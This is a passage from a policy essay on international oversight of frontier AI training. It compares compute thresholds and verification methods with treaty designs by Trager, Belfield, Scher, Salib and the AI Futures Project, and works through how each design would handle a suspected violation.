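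| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Time for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month |
| **Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre** | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |

A high limit is much easier to verify than a low one. Breaking a 10²⁷ limit within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which satellites would probably detect. A limit of 10²⁴ is more cautious, but inspectors could not rely on satellites to enforce it and would need nearly complete records of who owns the chips.

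Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On this trend, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year after R1's release and 4.4 × 10²³ after two. Such a model would become legal under the draft agreement after about 15 months and would no longer need approval after five and a half years.

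To keep the same abilities out of reach, the body would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the draft now starts to require approval. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. AI systems that automate research could speed up progress further.

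Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also examine the code and data of permitted training runs for signs of banned methods, but acknowledges that it may be hard to define which improvements to the data should count. Even with a good definition, inspectors would be looking for ideas, which are far harder to find than data centres. In the United States, a ban on publishing the research would also face the First Amendment problems discussed earlier.

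### Which methods are ready?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for months:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
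- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If fully developed, each method could provide evidence of compliance by itself, and a government that used several would not depend on any one of them. The last three need no new technology, so states could start using them soonest. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until engineers have done much more development and testing.

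Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by readiness. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Usable now** | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, basic power monitoring, export controls |
| **Needs engineering** | A register of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
| **Needs research** | Meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
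| **Speculative** | Training runs that start only if several governments approve |

Ansari found that the measures a treaty would need most are among the least developed. One estimate is that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough, which means 2032 to 2034 if work began now. The simpler methods also have gaps. For example, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. Such false alarms could break up an agreement that everyone was keeping.

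However, Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. IAEA seals work the same way.

Researchers made some progress on inspection methods in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The method covers declared chips but does not detect undeclared ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to customers as novel. It suggests testing such methods on exported chips first. The United States could do this without a treaty because it already controls those exports.

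AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for better technology. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to internal messages, code and computing records. Chip makers' production and sales records would help reveal hidden projects. Inspectors with this much access could probably enforce detailed rules, including limits on using AI to automate AI research.

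The plan solves the technical problem by accepting all the loss of secrecy that inspection entails. The essay argues that states can easily steal the secrets anyway. Even if that is true, a government that barred all foreigners from two American models in June 2026 is unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors to read the company's code.

### Which differences would make a body impractical?

Two of the differences mainly affect what inspectors should look at. Because AI is general-purpose, most chips will be doing harmless work, so inspectors would need to check what large groups of chips are doing, not just who owns them. Chemical inspectors already do something similar in private factories, so private ownership doesn't rule out inspection either.

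The lack of a good measure of ability is a more serious problem. A treaty banning models above a certain level of ability would be very hard to enforce, because the parties would argue about every test. An international body could instead use compute to decide which models to examine closely, as the European Union does with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The body would miss some dangerous models that needed little compute, but it would not have to inspect millions of harmless ones.

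Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them, so no inspectorate can control their spread. An international body could still act earlier, by overseeing large training runs and requiring tests before a developer releases the weights. But a single country outside the agreement could undo this work everywhere by publishing a dangerous model, so wide membership matters more than it does for most arms treaties.

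Rapid gains in training efficiency are the difference from uranium most likely to make an international body fail in the long run. The computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. With present methods, inspectors could probably verify a high limit on the largest training runs for several years, if the United States and China both admitted them and chip production stayed concentrated. They could not indefinitely prevent developers from reaching a particular level of ability without also controlling research, and nobody has shown how to verify such controls.

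## Which designs would meet the objections?

An international oversight body could depart from the IAEA model by checking governments instead of companies, rewarding its members with chips, or beginning with only the United States and China. Five published designs take these approaches. They differ mainly in whom a leading country has to let in and what happens to a country that refuses to join.

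### Checking the regulator instead of the company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's laws and regulators were good enough.

One proposed model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. Its members assess each country's laws and supervision rather than inspecting banks, and publish a list of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion.

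Members would enforce the AI certificate through trade restrictions. They would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods that rely on AI, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. After a transition period, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to remain certified. Governments often avoid punishing a violator because they would lose trade, but under this rule a member that did nothing would risk losing its own certificate.

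This design deals with the legal and secrecy objections better than any other, because Congress would not have to let foreign officials search American companies, and trade secrets would stay with American regulators. Congress would still have to create a regulator with power over training runs and authorise the import bans. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them. A leading country would join to keep its export markets.

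The import ban would be hard to apply. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but they can't tell from a car whether its designers used an uncertified AI model. A ban on selling chips would be easier to enforce.

The design also leaves out AI that states build under their direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. It would cover Anthropic's Mythos because a private company built it, but a government could escape the rules by taking over a project. Trager and colleagues accept this exclusion because they expect military agreements to take much longer to reach. The racing objection therefore remains, since two countries could meet the minimum standards and still compete.

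### Chips as a reward for joining

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) also starts with national regulators. Developers would first notify their government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. An International AI Agency would monitor the national systems and, in time, try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries the agency had certified could import advanced chips.

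Belfield describes a way to audit a data centre while revealing little about its work. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Chips are a strong incentive for countries that cannot make them. Belfield points out that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

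The last part of the plan is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Companies would have to share their methods with one another and with allied governments. Merging their projects would reduce the number of competitors, but it would leave an American-led bloc competing with China, and hostility between the two could make both less careful.

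Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase of the joint project. Until then, China, which is developing its own chips, would have little reason to join. The plan also depends on lasting domestic support. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that regulating frontier AI was already American policy, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind that policy four months later.

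### A halt run by two governments

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. Under their draft treaty, the two governments would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to large groups of chips. Frontier training would stop until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, which might take decades.

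The draft deals with the racing objection most directly, because it would stop both leaders at once. It would also place the heaviest demands on them. Washington would need a law capping training, a warrant procedure for inspectors and research restrictions that courts might reject. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and imposing costs on industry and investors.

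A leader would accept these drawbacks only out of fear. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction should be frightening enough, but they judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

The treaty would put heavy pressure on countries that stayed out. Only members could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they would refuse to sell such equipment to others. They could also impose sanctions and eventually disrupt a dangerous project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses destroying infrastructure as one possible measure. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, a deal between the two powers would hold back superintelligence only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

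Members would keep their existing chips so that people could still use current AI systems. A government that openly left the treaty could therefore resume training quickly. If members had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give everyone else time to react.

### Making it costly to refuse

A government that wants a treaty still has to persuade its rival to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The essay concludes that Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

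Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing expects a payoff of 5 from racing and 3 from a deal that leaves it second. It will race, but if American restrictions would cut the payoff from racing to 2, it does better to sign. A milder threat would be enough if Washington also offered better terms.

Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, and American law already lets the executive branch restrict them, so it could threaten China with restrictions without a new statute. Making the threat would also expose no secrets. But it would provide no way to check whether China is complying, so a deal reached this way would still need inspectors in both countries. It would also need an American law to bind American developers.

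The design addresses the claim that China would never stop, but not the doubt about whether the United States would. It also requires China to believe that it will face the restrictions if, and only if, it refuses. After the new chip controls in November, China may expect restrictions whatever it does.

China can retaliate too. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year.

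### Racing slowly and in public

The AI Futures Project would let research continue, but in the open. Its *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a recommendation rather than a forecast, as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes the deal. The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Training continues under a shared ceiling on capability, which rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to control stronger systems.

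Under the plan that Daniel Kokotajlo helped write, each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and everyone else could verify what those companies were doing (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo). American law would therefore have to make developers publish their research and admit Chinese auditors.

Plan A reduces the secrecy problem by having developers publish how they train their models. An inspector would then have less to steal, although the weights would stay private. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong worries that the monitoring equipment could let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, and thinks the plan's safeguards against this are thin.

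China would join because it is behind in the AI race and the deal would give it a tie. The United States joins because the story assumes it makes wise decisions. The plan expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, another LessWrong post. Countries outside the original deal would get access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates if they followed the rules, but they would have little say in those rules. The plan gives a 5% to 20% chance that something like it happens.

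The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the roughly 20 million frontier chips counted in 2026. If one government hid all 300,000, it could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. The AI Futures Project still expects that a secret effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's new data centres, to deter cheating. China would build its centres in Canada and the United States would build its centres in Mongolia, so that each country could easily reach the other's. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working.

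In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that the plan would make a breakdown more dangerous. The world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

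Davidson leans towards pausing the construction of data centres and chip factories first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less computing power for a sudden race, but secret projects could copy the software more easily than they could get chips.

### One suspected violation under two designs

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. An American developer reports a run of 8 × 10²⁵, but a former engineer tells a newspaper that the run will use 2 × 10²⁶. A run of the larger size would take about two months on 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier.

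Under the certification system, the American regulator demands the company's logs and compares them with its electricity use. If the engineer is right, the regulator stops the run and fines the company under American law, and the international organisation does not have to act.

If the regulator clears the company but other governments do not believe the regulator, they can complain to the organisation. The organisation then reviews whether the regulator has the powers, staff and independence that the standards require. Its finding is about the regulator, so the organisation may never establish what the company did. If the regulator fails the review, the United States loses its certificate. Members must then block American products that rely on AI, and may have to stop supplying chips to the United States.

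This would hurt American developers, which depend on foreign factories and customers, but also the members, whose businesses and hospitals use American AI. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not added Russia to its blacklist of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. An AI organisation would probably find it even harder to punish the United States. The review would also take longer than two months, so the company would have its model before the review ended.

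Under Plan A, the run takes place in a data centre full of monitoring equipment. Chinese auditors might see within days that the run will exceed the limit and tell the American regulator, which could stop it. But if Washington denied the violation, no court or panel would decide who was right.

*AI 2040* describes a similar dispute in 2031, over a risky line of research at a Chinese company. Regulators in the two countries disagree, and their leaders bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The LessWrong critic thinks governments will want a better procedure than this before they give a rival the power to wreck their economies. One of the plan's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that the plan would improve on the present situation even without one.

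If the talks failed, China could destroy the American data centres, and the United States would then destroy China's. Davidson doubts that China would attack first. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would stop China from punishing the violation. While it hesitated, the Americans could copy the new model's weights to somewhere safe.

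A smaller penalty would be more believable. China could withhold the encrypted messages from one American company's chips until inspectors had established the facts. The United States could do the same to a Chinese company, so both would have reason to be careful. Scher and colleagues also put more steps between an accusation and an attack, including a dispute process and sanctions. But their council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. If it could act only when both agreed, each could protect its own companies.

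### Who goes first?

Most of these designs could start small. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a few states if a wider agreement takes too long. Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to do the same. For example, the United States could require its developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research.

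A government can also make its promise conditional. Congress could pass a cap that takes effect once China adopts the same cap and inspectors can check it. The cap would lapse if the inspectors lost access. This would answer the complaint that America was stopping alone. But too many conditions can prevent an agreement from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named countries to ratify it first, and 30 years after it opened for signature, it still has not taken effect. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring only the United States and China to ratify it at first.

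The order of the steps also matters, as it did in 1946. Each country could begin by opening one large data centre to the other's inspectors, instead of declaring all its data centres at the start.

Success at one stage would not guarantee success at the next. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring may detect a violation but does not give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as its leaders and relative power change. He also disputes the claim that Plan A needs no trust, arguing that each side would still have to trust the declarations, monitoring equipment and inspectors.

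### Weak limits or dangerous enforcement

The table compares what each design asks of the leading countries with how it treats those that stay out.

| Design | Foreign inspectors in leaders' data centres | Limit on leaders' training | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trager and colleagues** | Not required | Minimum safety standards | Import bans, perhaps no chips |
| **Belfield** | Possibly, at a late stage | Approval by national regulators | No advanced chips |
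| **Scher and colleagues** | Yes | Long halt | No AI chips, sanctions, possibly force |
| **Salib** | Needed to verify a deal | Mutual slowdown | Pressure on China to join |
| **AI Futures Project** | Yes | Shared ceiling that rises | Benefits for following the rules, little say |

The designs that are easiest for a leading country to accept would restrain it least. The United States could probably join a certification system without slowing any of its training runs. Such a system might still prevent accidents and give regulators practice, but it would not stop a race between two governments that both meet the standards.

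The stricter designs could lead to conflict with countries that never agreed to them. Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons would not initially belong to a council of the United States and China. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Russia, Britain and France could each veto that approval. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

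Supporters can reply that force would rarely be necessary, because few other countries could build a frontier model without imported chips. This argument is good while computing power is so concentrated, but it will weaken as training gets more efficient.
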